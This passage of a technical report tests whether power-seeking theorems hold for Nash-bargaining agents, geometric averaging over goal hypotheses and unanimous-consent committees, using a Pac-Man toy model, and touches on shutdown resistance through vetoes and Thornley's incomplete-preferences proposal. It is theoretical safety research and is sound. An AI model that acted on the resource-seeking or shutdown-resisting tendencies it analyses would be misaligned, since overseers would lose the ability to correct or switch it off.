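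The orbit now has 24 deals, because a full permutation can also give the frozen screen a different card. Suppose the four cards are (6, 1), (3, 3), (1, 6) and (2, 2), and the agent cannot randomize between outcomes. If the frozen screen has (2, 2), both members prefer (3, 3), and Pac-Man goes to whichever ending has that card. If the frozen screen has any other card, every alternative is worse for at least one member, so the screen stays frozen. B leads in 4 deals and A leads in 2, so the inequality holds, but the other 18 deals are ties in which Pac-Man reaches neither set.

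The proof no longer applies if the disagreement outcome is in A. Suppose it is the ghost, whose card is (6, 1), and the apple's card is (1, 6). Choosing the ghost gives the members gains of 0 and 0. After the ghost and the apple swap cards, the apple has (6, 1), but the members now compare it with the ghost's new card, (1, 6), so choosing the apple gives them gains of 5 and −5. The agent has no reason to treat the apple as it previously treated the ghost, so the flip from A to B may not happen. Every swap that carries A onto a separate copy moves all the outcomes in A, including the disagreement outcome, so the proof can't use any of these swaps.

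A disagreement outcome in B weakens the guarantee less. If it is the cherry, swapping the ghost and the apple doesn't move it, so the theorem still guarantees a factor of 1. With a thousand fruits, one of which is the disagreement outcome, 999 of the swaps still leave that outcome fixed.

*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) studies compromise between agents who cannot affect each other, and considers disagreement points that depend on the parties' actions. If they disagree, each party might pursue its own goal, or the outcome might be a threat point, where each party takes the action that would most improve its position in the bargain. Applying the extension to either kind of point would also require checking that the swaps preserve who controls which action, since both depend on that.

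### Three outcomes, with and without lotteries

For the rest of the section, the ghost, the cherry and the apple have the cards (6, 1), (3, 3) and (1, 6) in one of six arrangements, and the members have equal weight unless stated otherwise. The table shows how many arrangements favour each set. The last column compares the probabilities of ending up in A and in B.

| Disagreement point | Certain endings only | Any lottery allowed |
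|---|---|---|
| Fixed at (0, 0) | B 4, A 2 | B 2, ties 4 |
| The ghost | A 6 | B 2, A 4 |
| The cherry | B 6 | B 4, ties 2 |

With fixed disagreement numbers and no lotteries, (3, 3) has the largest product, and it goes to a fruit in four of the six deals, as the extension predicts.

With the ghost as the disagreement outcome, Pac-Man dies in all six deals. The second member would lose 2 in a move from (3, 3) to (6, 1), and the first member would lose 3 in the reverse move. A move between any other two cards would also leave one member worse off, so the restriction on losses rules out both fruits. The agent behaves exactly like the rule that always picks the ghost, even though each member would prefer some other ending in four of the six deals.

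This happens because the members disagree. If the cards were (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3), both members would want to leave the ghost unless it had (3, 3), and B would win in four deals out of six. In general, leaving indifference aside, the agent stays with the ghost if no other card is better for every member. The share of deals in which Pac-Man dies is therefore the share of cards that no other card beats for every member. That share is one card in three when the members agree completely, and all three in the original example.

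Ruling out lotteries restricts Nash's theory, which relies on them to make the feasible set convex, but the middle column of the table still describes a recognized form of bargaining. Nakamura also considers non-convex problems, to cover situations where randomization is invalid or prohibited. Mariotti (1998), in *Nash bargaining theory when the number of alternatives can be finite*, characterizes the Nash solution for finite sets of alternatives. *WPO, COV and IIA bargaining solutions* shows that on finite sets, any rule satisfying a weak form of Pareto optimality, scale invariance and independence of irrelevant alternatives selects from the maximizers of a weighted Nash product.

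### Why mixtures matter

An expected utility maximizer never needs to randomize, because its objective is linear and a mixture is worth only the average of its parts. The Nash product is not linear, so randomizing can increase it. For example, an even mixture of (6, 1) and (1, 6) gives each member an expected utility of 3.5, for a product of 12.25, compared with 6 for either outcome alone and 9 for (3, 3).

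With fixed disagreement numbers, the agent therefore chooses this mixture in every deal. If the ghost has (3, 3), the mixture consists of the cherry and the apple, so Pac-Man survives. In the other four deals, the ghost has one of the two cards in the mixture, so Pac-Man dies with probability one half.

With the ghost as the disagreement outcome, lotteries sometimes let Pac-Man escape. If the ghost has (3, 3), neither fruit is acceptable by itself, but an even chance of each is worth 3.5 to both members, more than the 3 they get by default. One of them will end up worse off than at the ghost once the coin lands, but Nash allows this, since the parties may use "a probability method to decide who is to gain in the end". If the ghost has (6, 1), any lottery that gives the fruits some probability is worth less than 6 to the first member, and the same is true for the second member if the ghost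 has (1, 6). Nash considers only cases in which both parties can gain, so the rule needs a convention here, and the natural one is to keep the disagreement outcome. Pac-Man then dies in four of the six deals. This reverses the usual ratio, so both the proof and its conclusion fail in this case.

### Counting probabilities instead of choices

Let A and B be sets of outcomes. An agent that picks an even mixture of ghost and apple has not chosen an element of either set, so the claim has to be about the probability of ending up in each set. Let q(X) be the total probability that the chosen lottery gives to the outcomes in X. If B contains n copies of A, the restated claim is that in every joint orbit, at least n times as many profiles have q(B) > q(A) as have q(A) > q(B).

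Lemma B.9 also proves this version, because it requires only a quantity that never falls when the set grows and that the swaps preserve. Enlarging X can only add to the probability that the chosen lottery gives it. If the rule is neutral, the swaps preserve this probability, because relabelling the outcomes relabels the chosen lottery in the same way and any relabelling maps the set of all lotteries onto itself. The claim covers only sets of outcomes because there are often several ways to split a lottery into other gambles, so its weight on a set of gambles isn't always well defined.

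The restated claim also better describes what happens to Pac-Man when the agent always takes the random device, which gives each of the three endings an equal chance. Counting choices made all six deals ties, but counting probabilities gives B two thirds in every deal.

A further condition is that the agent must treat outcomes alike when it chooses among lotteries that give the members the same utilities. Nash's solution fixes those utilities, but several lotteries may provide them. Treutlein points out that parties who can't communicate may each pick a different way of reaching the same solution, and that one of them may then do worse than under disagreement. A single agent doesn't have this coordination problem, but it still has to choose one of the lotteries.

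Suppose the cards are (5, 1), (3, 3) and (1, 5), with disagreement fixed at (0, 0). The (3, 3) card has the largest product, but an even mixture of the other two is also worth 3 to each member, and so is any lottery that combines that mixture with the (3, 3) card. If the agent picks uniformly at random from these equivalent lotteries, the (3, 3) card gets probability one half on average and the others get a quarter each. B then leads in four deals and ties in two. But if the agent always picks the equivalent lottery that gives the ghost the highest probability, Pac-Man is certain to die when the ghost has (3, 3) and dies half the time otherwise. A then leads in two deals and B leads in none, so the conclusion is false. If the agent instead preferred certainty, which is a neutral preference, it would pick the (3, 3) card, and B would lead in four deals and A in two.

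### How common are the ties?

The four ties in the table occur because the weights are equal and the cards are mirror images. With weights of ⅔ and ⅓, the best lottery gives about 73 per cent to (6, 1) and 27 per cent to (1, 6). The ghost is then more likely than the fruits only if it has (6, 1), so B leads in four deals and A in two.

Ties also become rarer as B grows. The best point for two members lies on the edge of the set of attainable utilities, which consists of line segments between pairs of cards, so a two-member agent never needs to mix more than two outcomes. An agent with k members never needs to mix more than k. With one ghost, 999 fruits, fixed disagreement numbers and a unique best lottery, the ghost has any chance in at most 2 deals out of 1,000. A second member makes the comparison within a deal less clear-cut, but averaged over the orbit, Pac-Man still dies with probability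 exactly 1 in 1,000.

This reassurance doesn't apply to an agent whose disagreement outcome is the ghost. If the 1,000 cards ran from (1, 1000) to (1000, 1), with the two numbers on each card adding up to 1,001, no lottery could help one member without hurting the other. Pac-Man would therefore stay with the ghost however the cards were dealt and however many fruits there were.

### Shuffling the disagreement outcome too

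The theorem holds again if we treat the choice of disagreement outcome as part of the parameter. Swapping ghost and cherry then also turns a rule that falls back on the ghost into one that falls back on the cherry, which restores neutrality. The example has 18 combinations of a deal and a disagreement outcome. Without lotteries, the agent always stays where it starts, so B wins in 12 and A in 6. With lotteries, B leads in 10, A leads in 4, and they tie in 4.

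*Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem* (Roth, 1977) describes the disagreement point as the utility of the "status quo", and the status quo is usually known. Shuffling the disagreement point makes sense if we have no idea what the agent does when its members fail to agree. If we know that the agent shuts down in that case, we should hold that outcome fixed and use the ghost's row of the table.

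## Does geometric averaging over possible goals weaken the tendency?

The weights in a Nash product can represent credences instead of bargaining power. An agent that is unsure which of several utility functions is correct can treat each one as a goal hypothesis and weight it by how likely it thinks that hypothesis is. *Geometric Rationality* (Garrabrant, 2022), a series of blog posts, defends a family of methods that includes this one. Geometric averaging alone doesn't weaken the agent's tendency to favor the larger set of outcomes, as measured by the count of permutations, even though the agent tries to do tolerably well by every hypothesis. It can weaken the tendency when combined with a hypothesis whose values are not permuted.

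### The geometric expectation

An ordinary, or arithmetic, expectation multiplies each number by its probability and adds the results. A geometric expectation raises each number to the power of its probability and multiplies the results. For two equally likely numbers, 0.9 and 0.4, the arithmetic expectation is 0.65 and the geometric one is √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6. For 1 and 0.3, the arithmetic expectation is still 0.65, but the geometric one falls to about 0.55 because the numbers are further apart.

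Garrabrant uses "geometric rationality" loosely, for techniques that tend to maximize this quantity. They include Nash bargaining, Kelly betting (a rule for sizing bets) and Thompson sampling (a rule for exploring uncertain options). *Geometric Rationality is Not VNM Rational*, a post in which he rejects the independence axiom of expected utility theory, gives a narrower definition. The agent has a probability distribution over utility functions with values in an interval, which we can take to run from 0 to 1. It ranks a lottery x by

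(x·u₁)^p₁ × … × (x·u_k)^p_k

where p₁ to p_k are the credences in the hypotheses u₁ to u_k. The agent takes an ordinary expectation over what will happen in the world, and a geometric expectation over the utility functions. The result is a weighted Nash product with every disagreement number set to 0.

Two kinds of average are used for the sake of fairness. Within one hypothesis, a gain in one possible world can make up for a loss in another because the same utility function scores both, but a gain under one hypothesis doesn't make up for a loss under a rival one. *Unpacking Geometric Rationality* (2025), a later exposition, says that Garrabrant's ordinary expectations mark the places where fairness isn't required. It also reports his warning that if these places are too small, the agent may never really maximize anything.

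Pac-Man illustrates what he means. Suppose there are three hypotheses, with credences 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and each values a different ending at 1 and the other two at 0. An agent that averages arithmetically always chooses the ending favoured by the most credible hypothesis. A geometric agent randomizes, giving each ending a probability equal to the credence of the hypothesis that favours it. (*Unpacking Geometric Rationality* uses the same calculation to derive Thompson sampling.) There are six ways to deal the three endings to the hypotheses. The arithmetic agent dies for certain in two of these deals and never in the others. The geometric agent dies with probability 0.6 in two deals, 0.3 in two and 0.1 in two. In four of the six deals, each agent is more likely to reach a fruit than to die. Both die one third of the time on average, so geometric averaging spreads the deaths more evenly across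 the deals without changing their overall rate.

People disagree about whether goal hypotheses should be treated as parties at all. Another blog post, *Does internal bargaining and geometric rationality explain ADHD & OCD?*, points out that maximizing ordinary expected value yields the highest expected total, even in repeated games, and holds that geometric averaging makes sense only as cooperation among subagents. A commenter replies that bargaining requires entities with their own beliefs, preferences and actions, and that the parts of a mind may not be like that. This is a good objection to geometric averaging as a theory of minds, but it doesn't affect the power-seeking theorems, which require only the formula.

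### Three rules with one name

At least three rules could be called geometric averaging. The derivations and counts in the rest of this section are original to this report and do not appear in any published theorem.

| What the agent averages geometrically | Formula for a lottery x | Rescaling a utility function | Adding a constant to it | Covered by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utilities, across hypotheses | Product of (x·uᵢ)^pᵢ | No effect | Can change the choice | Extension to profiles |
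| Utilities of outcomes, within a lottery | Product of u(o)^x(o) over the outcomes o | No effect | Can change the choice | Theorem A.13, using log utility |
| Boltzmann choice probabilities, across hypotheses | Product of qᵢ(x)^pᵢ, adjusted to add up to 1 | Can change the probabilities | No effect | Theorem A.13, using the weighted sum |

Garrabrant's definition takes the geometric average across hypotheses. A lottery's score depends only on its list of expected utilities, and relabeling the outcomes doesn't change which credence belongs to which hypothesis. All profiles with values between 0 and 1 are allowed, so permuting the outcomes always gives another allowed profile. The extension therefore applies even when the credences are very unequal, under the same conditions on randomizing and tie-breaking as for any Nash product.

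Grouping the hypotheses doesn't weaken the tendency either. *Unpacking Geometric Rationality* considers two societies that each combine their members' goals geometrically and then bargain with each other. The result generally differs from a single bargain among all the members, because each society subtracts its own disagreement value from its own product, which leaves cross terms. How the hypotheses are grouped can therefore change what the agent does. But if the disagreement values don't depend on any particular outcome, the grouped rule is still neutral, and B still has its n-to-1 majority.

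Harwood's *Geometric Averaging in Consequentialist Ethics* applies the geometric mean to a single utility function u, averaging over the outcomes of a lottery. An even chance of outcomes worth 0.9 and 0.4 then scores 0.6. The logarithm of the score is the ordinary expectation of log utility, so the agent makes the same choices as an expected utility maximizer whose utility function is ln u. Permuting u permutes ln u in the same way, so Theorem A.13 applies. Harwood resists treating the two agents as the same, since people can agree about the value of every sure outcome and still disagree about how to average. He may be right that the agents value different things, but the theorem still applies because it concerns only their choices.

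This rule can still weaken the pull of a larger set in cases where the theorem gives no guarantee. A geometric mean is never higher than the arithmetic mean of the same numbers so, as Harwood notes, a geometric agent accepts a gamble over a sure outcome only when an arithmetic agent with the same utilities would too. He describes a population that grows by 50 per cent or shrinks by 40 per cent each generation on a coin toss. Its expected size rises by 5 per cent per generation, but its geometric average falls by about 5 per cent.

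In the earlier Pac-Man menu, A is certain death by the ghost and B holds two 30–70 gambles between the fruits. Suppose the three outcomes have utilities of 10, 4 and 0.1, in any order. If death has utility 10, the arithmetic and geometric agents both choose A, and if it has utility 0.1, both choose B. If death has utility 4, the better gamble has an arithmetic mean of about 7 and a geometric mean of about 2.5, so only the arithmetic agent chooses B. Of the six ways to assign the utilities, the arithmetic agent chooses B in four and the geometric agent chooses B in two.

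B contains no copy of A here, so neither count conflicts with Theorem A.13. The effect is also just risk aversion, and it reverses if death is the gamble and survival is the certain option. Harwood shows that the two averages lead to approximately the same choices when the possible gains and losses are small compared with what the agent already has.

Selection gives some reason to expect agents that average geometrically. Kelly bettors, who maximize the geometric mean of their wealth, almost certainly end up with all the money given enough time. In the last of his posts, *Local Memes Against Geometric Rationality*, Garrabrant suggests that natural selection might have favoured similar habits, though he calls the case "far from sound".

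**Pooled choice probabilities.** An agent could instead work out how it would behave under each hypothesis and combine the behaviours. Suppose that under hypothesis i it would be a Boltzmann agent with temperature T, so that the probability of choosing x is proportional to exp(x·uᵢ/T). Raising these probabilities to the powers p₁ to p_k and multiplying them adds the exponents, so the pooled probability is proportional to

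exp((p₁ x·u₁ + … + p_k x·u_k)/T).

The pooled rule is a Boltzmann rule for the credence-weighted sum of the utility functions, so Turner and Tadepalli's theorem covers it. If the temperatures differ, the weights become pᵢ/Tᵢ and the theorem still applies. Despite its name, the rule has little of the fairness that Garrabrant wants. With equal credences and the cards (20, 1), (8, 3) and (4, 5), maximizing the Nash product selects (8, 3), but the pooled rule is most likely to select (20, 1), which has the highest sum.

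### Where zero lies

Garrabrant's rule requires non-negative utilities, because a negative expected utility raised to a fractional power generally isn't a real number. Adding a large enough constant to the utilities makes them non-negative, but someone has to choose the constant, and that choice can change what the agent does.

*Unpacking Geometric Rationality* raises this as a serious problem. Garrabrant suggests applying geometric averages to natural features of the world that can't fall below zero, such as dollars or coconuts. The post argues, however, that an agent acting over time can still lose coconuts. Nash bargaining avoids this by using the disagreement point as its zero, but according to the post, some decision problems probably don't have one.

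For power-seeking, it matters whether the zero refers to a particular outcome. If each hypothesis's zero is set at its worst outcome, whichever that is, no particular outcome is singled out, so the extension still applies. If the zero is instead set at the value of being shut down, shutdown becomes a disagreement outcome. The proof then fails if shutdown belongs to A, for the same reason it failed when the ghost was the disagreement outcome for Pac-Man's members.

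If an option has zero utility under any hypothesis with positive credence, its product is zero, however small that credence and however good the option is under the other hypotheses. Scaling every utility function to run from 0 to 1 therefore gives each hypothesis's worst ending a product of zero. If three hypotheses have different worst endings, all three of Pac-Man's endings tie at zero. He can do better if he can randomize, because a lottery with some chance of a better ending has positive expected utility under each hypothesis.

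The veto is harsher within a lottery, and randomizing makes it worse. Harwood shows that any chance of an outcome worth zero brings the geometric mean to zero, so if extinction is worth zero, a 1 per cent risk of it scores the same as a 99 per cent risk. Log utility is undefined at zero, so Theorem A.13 can no longer be applied by taking logarithms. Lemma B.9 still applies, because relabelling leaves the geometric mean unchanged. But if every plan carries even a small risk of an outcome worth zero, the agent is indifferent among them, and its behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties.

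At the other extreme, adding the same very large constant M to every utility makes Garrabrant's rule behave almost like a weighted sum, since ln(M + u) is close to ln M + u/M when M is large. Depending on where we set zero, the agent can therefore follow anything from strict vetoes to ordinary arithmetic averaging. The power-seeking tendency holds under all of these rules, provided we permute every hypothesis.

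### Holding one hypothesis fixed

Designers may well be sure of one hypothesis and unsure of the rest. Suppose the agent gives credence 0.2 to a fixed hypothesis, which always values the ghost at 1 and each fruit at 0.01. It gives the remaining 0.8 to a free hypothesis, which can assign the values 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2 to the three endings in any of the six possible orders.

If Pac-Man can choose only endings that are certain, the geometric agent compares 1^0.2 × g^0.8 for the ghost with 0.01^0.2 × b^0.8 for the better fruit, where g and b are their values to the free hypothesis. It leaves the ghost only if b/g is greater than 100^¼, or about 3.16. An arithmetic agent compares 0.2 + 0.8g with 0.002 + 0.8b, and leaves the ghost if b is greater than g by more than 0.2475. Each row of the table stands for two deals.

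| Ghost's value, g | Better fruit's value, b | Arithmetic choice | Geometric choice, certain endings only | Geometric agent's chance of a fruit, any lottery allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5 | Ghost | Ghost | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | Fruit | Ghost | 56% |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | Fruit | Fruit | 75% |

When every available ending is certain, the geometric agent picks the ghost in four deals out of six, which reverses the usual majority. The arithmetic agent avoids the ghost in four. The proof fails in the middle row. Swapping the free hypothesis's values for the ghost and the better fruit turns that row into the top one, but the agent picks the ghost in both. A joint permutation would also have moved the fixed hypothesis's 1 to the fruit, and the agent would have picked the fruit. If we permute both hypotheses together, Pac-Man survives in four of the six deals, as the extension requires.

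So the reversal requires the fixed hypothesis, and geometric averaging gives that hypothesis more influence in this example. But the comparison with the arithmetic agent depends on units. Multiplying the fixed hypothesis's values by 10 would keep the arithmetic agent at the ghost in all six deals without changing the geometric agent's choices. The geometric agent's choices are sensitive to the zero point. Adding 0.5 to the fixed hypothesis's three values lowers the ratio needed for leaving from 3.16 to about 1.31, and the geometric agent then leaves in four deals.

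Garrabrant's definition allows randomizing, which also changes the count. The fruits are then more likely than the ghost in four deals (last column), so B gets its majority back. The average probability of death is still about 56 per cent, compared with one third when both hypotheses are permuted.

If the fixed hypothesis values the fruits at exactly 0, there is a simple formula for the randomizing agent. With credence w in the fixed hypothesis, and b greater than g, Pac-Man dies with probability

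w × b/(b − g),

or for certain if this is more than 1. The probability is never less than w, however many fruits there are. With w above one half, death is the likelier result in every deal, so the tendency disappears altogether.

A smaller credence weakens the tendency without removing it. Suppose w = 0.2, there are 999 fruits, and the free hypothesis's 1,000 values are evenly spaced from 0 to 1. The fruits are then more likely than the ghost in 60 per cent of deals, a factor of 1.5, whereas the extension would have guaranteed a factor of 999. An arithmetic agent leaves in 75 per cent of deals, a factor of 3. A geometric agent that can't randomize never chooses a fruit over the ghost, except possibly in a tie when the free hypothesis assigns the ghost a value of 0.

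When the fixed hypothesis has little credence, a score of exactly 0 has a much larger effect than a score near 0. At a credence of 0.01, and when every ending is certain, the fruit score would have to be below about 2 × 10⁻⁶⁵ to keep Pac-Man at the ghost in all six of the original deals. A score of exactly 0 would keep him there at any credence above 0. A designer who used a low-credence hypothesis to keep an agent away from B would therefore depend almost entirely on where the scale's zero point was set.

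The proof still works with a fixed hypothesis if that hypothesis is indifferent between the outcomes being swapped. Suppose it values the ghost and ten of the 999 fruits equally, and the other fruits at almost nothing. We can treat this hypothesis as part of the rule and permute only the free one. Swapping the ghost with any of those ten fruits leaves the fixed hypothesis unchanged, so by Lemma B.9, B still has a majority by a factor of 10.

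Geometric averaging strengthens the tendency if the fixed hypothesis favours B. If the original numbers are reversed, so that each fruit is worth 1 and the ghost 0.01 under the fixed hypothesis, the geometric agent stays only if the ghost is worth more than 3.16 times as much as the better fruit under the free hypothesis. That ratio is at most 0.9 to 0.5, or 1.8, so the geometric agent leaves in all six deals, while the arithmetic agent still stays in two.

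## Do committees that need unanimous consent tend to seek power?

An agent with several members can settle their disputes by giving each one a veto. It then keeps the status quo, the outcome that stands unless the members approve a change, and leaves it only for an alternative that is at least as good for every member and better for at least one. Whether such a committee tends to end up in the larger set of outcomes depends mostly on where it starts. If the status quo is in the smaller set, the committee may stay there under most or even all permutations of its members' goals. If the status quo is in the larger set, the vetoes help keep it there. The derivations and counts in this section are this report's own unless credited otherwise.

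### Committees and incomplete preferences

Theorists often defend the model of a utility-maximizing agent with coherence arguments, which hold that an agent either acts as if it maximized some utility function or wastes resources. In the blog post *Why Subagents?*, Wentworth (2019) describes an agent that seems to do neither. It prefers pepperoni or mushroom pizza to plain cheese, and likes a pizza with both toppings best. But it won't swap pepperoni for mushroom, or mushroom for pepperoni. It isn't indifferent between the two, because an indifferent agent would accept either swap if it were free. The agent never pays for a series of trades that leaves it with the pizza it started with, so nobody can exploit it that way.

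A two-member committee behaves exactly this way if one member wants pepperoni, the other wants mushroom, and both must consent to any change. According to Wentworth, a committee like this can represent any preferences over a finite set of options, as long as they contain no cycles. The minimum number of members needed is the order dimension of the preferences, which is 2 for the pizza agent.

Wentworth's main real-world example is a financial market, where traders accept a deal only if none of them loses by it. How the market responds to an offer depends on how wealth is divided among the traders. They never spontaneously agree to divide it differently, so each possible division is a status quo that they can't leave by consent.

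### The swaps move the status quo

Suppose Pac-Man is drifting left towards the ghost and changes course only if both his members consent. The three endings have the cards (20, 1), (8, 3) and (4, 5), in any order. The members rank these cards in opposite orders, so any change would leave one of them worse off. Pac-Man therefore dies in all six deals. Each of the six neutral rules compared earlier on these cards favoured the ghost in at most two deals.

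The proof fails for the same reason it did when the ghost was the disagreement outcome in Nash bargaining. Permuting the cards changes what each ending is worth, but not which ending Pac-Man is drifting towards. Turner and Tadepalli's Lemma B.10 allows a rule to depend on a fixed feature only if the swaps leave that feature unchanged, and a status quo in A doesn't meet this condition.

How much of the tendency remains depends on how many cards are maximal. A card is maximal if no other card is at least as good for every member and better for one. If there are n outcomes, the ghost is the only element of A, and m of the n cards are maximal, then the committee stays whenever the ghost has a maximal card, as in the Nash example without lotteries. This happens in m/n of the deals, so the committee chooses from B and A in the ratio n − m to m. For a neutral rule that always picks a single card,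 the ratio would be n − 1 to 1. The committee matches that only if m is 1, which means that one card is best for everyone.

Incomplete preferences weaken the tendency to seek power only when the committee's members disagree about which outcome is best. Wentworth's pizza agent has no preference between pepperoni and mushroom, but it prefers the pizza with both toppings to all the others, so only one of its four cards is maximal. If we permuted the cards among the four pizzas and offered the agent the whole menu, it would leave the status quo in three quarters of the ways of dealing the cards, just as an ordinary maximizer would.

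### How often does the committee stay?

Real committee members rarely agree or disagree about everything. In a natural middle case, k members rank the n outcomes independently, with every ranking equally likely. This is the same as permuting each member's utilities separately and weighting every resulting profile equally. The chance of staying with the ghost is then M(n, k)/n, where M(n, k) is the expected number of outcomes that no other outcome beats in every member's ranking.

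One member has a single favourite, so M(n, 1) = 1. For more members, list the cards from best to worst according to the last member. Cards further down the list can't beat the card in position j, because the last member likes them less. That card is therefore maximal if none of the j − 1 cards above it is better for all of the other k − 1 members. This has probability M(j, k − 1)/j, since each of the first j cards is equally likely to be maximal among them. Adding up the positions gives

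M(n, k) = M(1, k − 1)/1 + M(2, k − 1)/2 + … + M(n, k − 1)/n.

For two members and three outcomes, the sum is 1 + ½ + ⅓, or about 1.83 maximal cards, so the committee stays with probability 0.61. The table gives this probability for other committees.

| Outcomes | 1 member | 2 members | 3 members | 5 members | 10 members |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.998 |
| 11 | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.49 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
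| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.007 | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.77 |

With three outcomes and two members, the average is 0.61, but the result varies widely with how the members' rankings agree. There are six ways to pair the members' numbers. In two of them, both members have the same favourite card, and B leads in four deals out of six. In three, there are two maximal cards, and A leads in four deals out of six. In the last, the rankings are opposite, and A leads in all six deals. Altogether, Pac-Man dies in 22 of the 36 profiles, which gives the average of 0.61.

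Ignoring ties, an extra member can only make staying more likely, since it adds a veto, while an extra option can only make leaving more likely, since it gives the members something else to approve. For any fixed number of members, enough options make leaving more likely than staying, because M(n, k) grows only about as fast as a power of the logarithm of n. But this can take a great many options. Four members are enough to make the committee stay more often than not with 11 outcomes, and eight are enough with 1,000.

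A little agreement among the members can make the committee much less likely to stay put. Suppose ten members agree that ten particular cards are better than the other 990, and disagree about everything else. At most ten cards can then be maximal, so the committee stays in at most 1 per cent of deals, compared with 77 per cent when the rankings are independent. The table probably overstates how often a real agent would stay put if its members all dislike the same catastrophes, and may well understate it if they compete for the same resources.

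The problem of counting maximal points is much older than this application. Díaz and Golin (2018), in *Smoothed Analysis of the Expected Number of Maximal Points in Two Dimensions*, note that these points are also called maxima, Pareto optima and skylines, and that there is a large literature on how many to expect among points drawn independently from some distribution. Bai, Devroye and Hwang (2005) study random points in a cube of any dimension. By their definition, one point dominates another if it is at least as high on every coordinate. This is the committee's test, with one coordinate for each member. They also bound how far the distribution of the number of maxima can differ from a bell curve.

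### Starting in the larger set

Suppose instead that Pac-Man is drifting towards the cherry. Two members with independent rankings again keep him on course in 22 of the 36 profiles. In the other 14, he goes to an approved ending that no other ending beats, choosing at random if there are two. B is then more likely in 28 profiles and A in 6, with 2 ties. The Nash product with fixed disagreement numbers gave 24 for B and 12 for A, so the vetoes strengthen the tendency.

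This is true for any number of outcomes. If the committee keeps a status quo in B with probability s, each of the other n − 1 outcomes, including the ghost, has probability (1 − s)/(n − 1). With two or more members, this is less than the 1/n that a neutral rule would give the ghost on average. With five members and eleven outcomes, the ghost's chance is about 2 per cent instead of 9 per cent.

If we don't know where the agent starts, we can permute the status quo too, as we did with the disagreement outcome. Pac-Man then has 108 combinations of a profile and a status quo. B leads in 70, A leads in 34, and 4 are ties, so B again leads at least twice as often as A.

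The choice of status quo can therefore matter more than the vetoes. If an agent is already running and holding resources, any of its members can veto switching it off, because that would be a change. But if the agent does nothing until its members approve an action, any of them can stop it from acquiring resources in the first place. Sometimes it isn't clear what "no change" means. When a ghost approaches Pac-Man, for example, it could mean that he stays where he is and dies, or that he stays alive by moving.

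### Can the members make a deal?

So far the members have only approved or vetoed each change as it came up. Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, argue that this is wasteful and that the members would do better to sign a contract first. In their example, again about pizza, John and David start with a default topping, cheese, and receive a few random offers to swap it for another. Both like sausage best and cheese least, but they disagree about anchovy. John vetoes any move from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any move from anchovy to pepperoni, although both prefer pepperoni to mushroom.

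In the contract, John gives up his veto with some probability and David gives up his with another, and a random draw decides this before the offers begin. They choose the probabilities so that they get anchovy as often as before. Then the only change is that some of their mushroom pizzas become pepperoni, which suits them both.

Wentworth and Lorell don't calculate the probability of ending up with each topping. The last three columns give it, out of 64, after three offers, each equally likely to be any of the four toppings not currently held.

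| Topping | David's utility | John's utility | With vetoes | If both always give way | With the randomized contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 | 14 | 19 | 17 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 | 9 | 7 | 9 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 | 37 | 37 | 37 |

If both men always gave way, anchovy would become rarer, so under the randomized contract John always gives way and David does so only with probability ⅔. Each gains 3/64 of a unit of expected utility.

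Wentworth and Lorell call preferences strongly incomplete if the agent prefers one option to another but has no preference between either one and a third. Here the three options are pepperoni, mushroom and anchovy. They argue that strong incompleteness always makes a profitable deal possible, and that an agent without it behaves like the maximizer of a single utility function. Unless bargaining breaks down, the members should therefore keep signing contracts until they have completed their preferences. Wentworth and Lorell present this argument as intuitive, not rigorous.

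If they are right, the committee becomes the kind of agent that Theorem A.13 covers. That seems to restore its tendency to seek power, but the contracts don't always help an agent whose status quo is in the smaller set.

Members with exactly opposed interests have nothing to trade, since whatever one gains from a contract the other loses. Such a committee has no preferences between any two outcomes, so its preferences aren't strongly incomplete, and Wentworth and Lorell count it as a utility maximizer that values every outcome equally. (By the same standard, the pizza agent in *Why Subagents?* was a utility maximizer too.) They allow a maximizer to refuse trades between options it values equally. This greatly changes the permutation count, although they say it makes no practical difference. A committee that breaks every tie in favour of the ghost dies in every deal. Theorem A.13 doesn't cover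 this committee, because its choices depend on which outcome is the status quo as well as on expected utilities.

Even when the members have something to trade, each will compare the contract with what it would get by refusing. With the cards (20, 1), (8, 3) and (4, 5) and the ghost as the status quo, contracts help only as much as lotteries helped the Nash bargainers. The members can agree on a lottery between the fruits if the ghost has the middle card, (8, 3). Otherwise the ghost is one member's favourite, so that member won't sign. Pac-Man therefore dies in four of the six deals instead of all six, which is still a majority.

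The improvement is smaller when the rankings are independent. With three cards and two members, a lottery helps only if the members rank the cards in opposite orders, the ghost has the middle card, and that card is worse for both members than some mixture of the other two. If all utilities are drawn independently from the same uniform distribution, these conditions have probabilities of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, which multiply to 1/36. Contracts therefore lower the chance of staying by 1/36, from 0.61 to 0.58.

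A contract that the members sign before they know where they will start could do much more. Suppose each of the three endings is equally likely to be the status quo. Staying put is then worth an average of about 10.7 to the first member and 3 to the second. A lottery with a 45 per cent chance of the ending worth (20, 1) and a 55 per cent chance of the one worth (4, 5) is worth 11.2 and 3.2, so both would sign. Because the contract doesn't mention the status quo, it is a neutral rule, and the extension to profiles applies. But it is too late to sign such a contract once the members know that they are heading for the ghost.

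### Thornley's reply

Elliott Thornley had proposed using incomplete preferences to build AI systems that don't resist being shut down, and Wentworth and Lorell presented their argument as bad news for such hopes. In his reply to the post, Thornley objects that they consider only one way of choosing with incomplete preferences, which he calls the myopic veto rule. An agent following this rule rejects any offer that one of its utility functions ranks below what it has now, without considering what it might get later. John and David get stuck with mushroom because they refuse anchovy without asking whether it could lead to pepperoni.

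Thornley argues that neither a farsighted nor a myopic agent has a reason to complete its preferences. A farsighted agent can see that anchovy leads to pepperoni, so it can plan the whole sequence of trades and get the pepperoni without completing its preferences. A myopic agent will miss the pepperoni but won't know it, so it has no reason to change.

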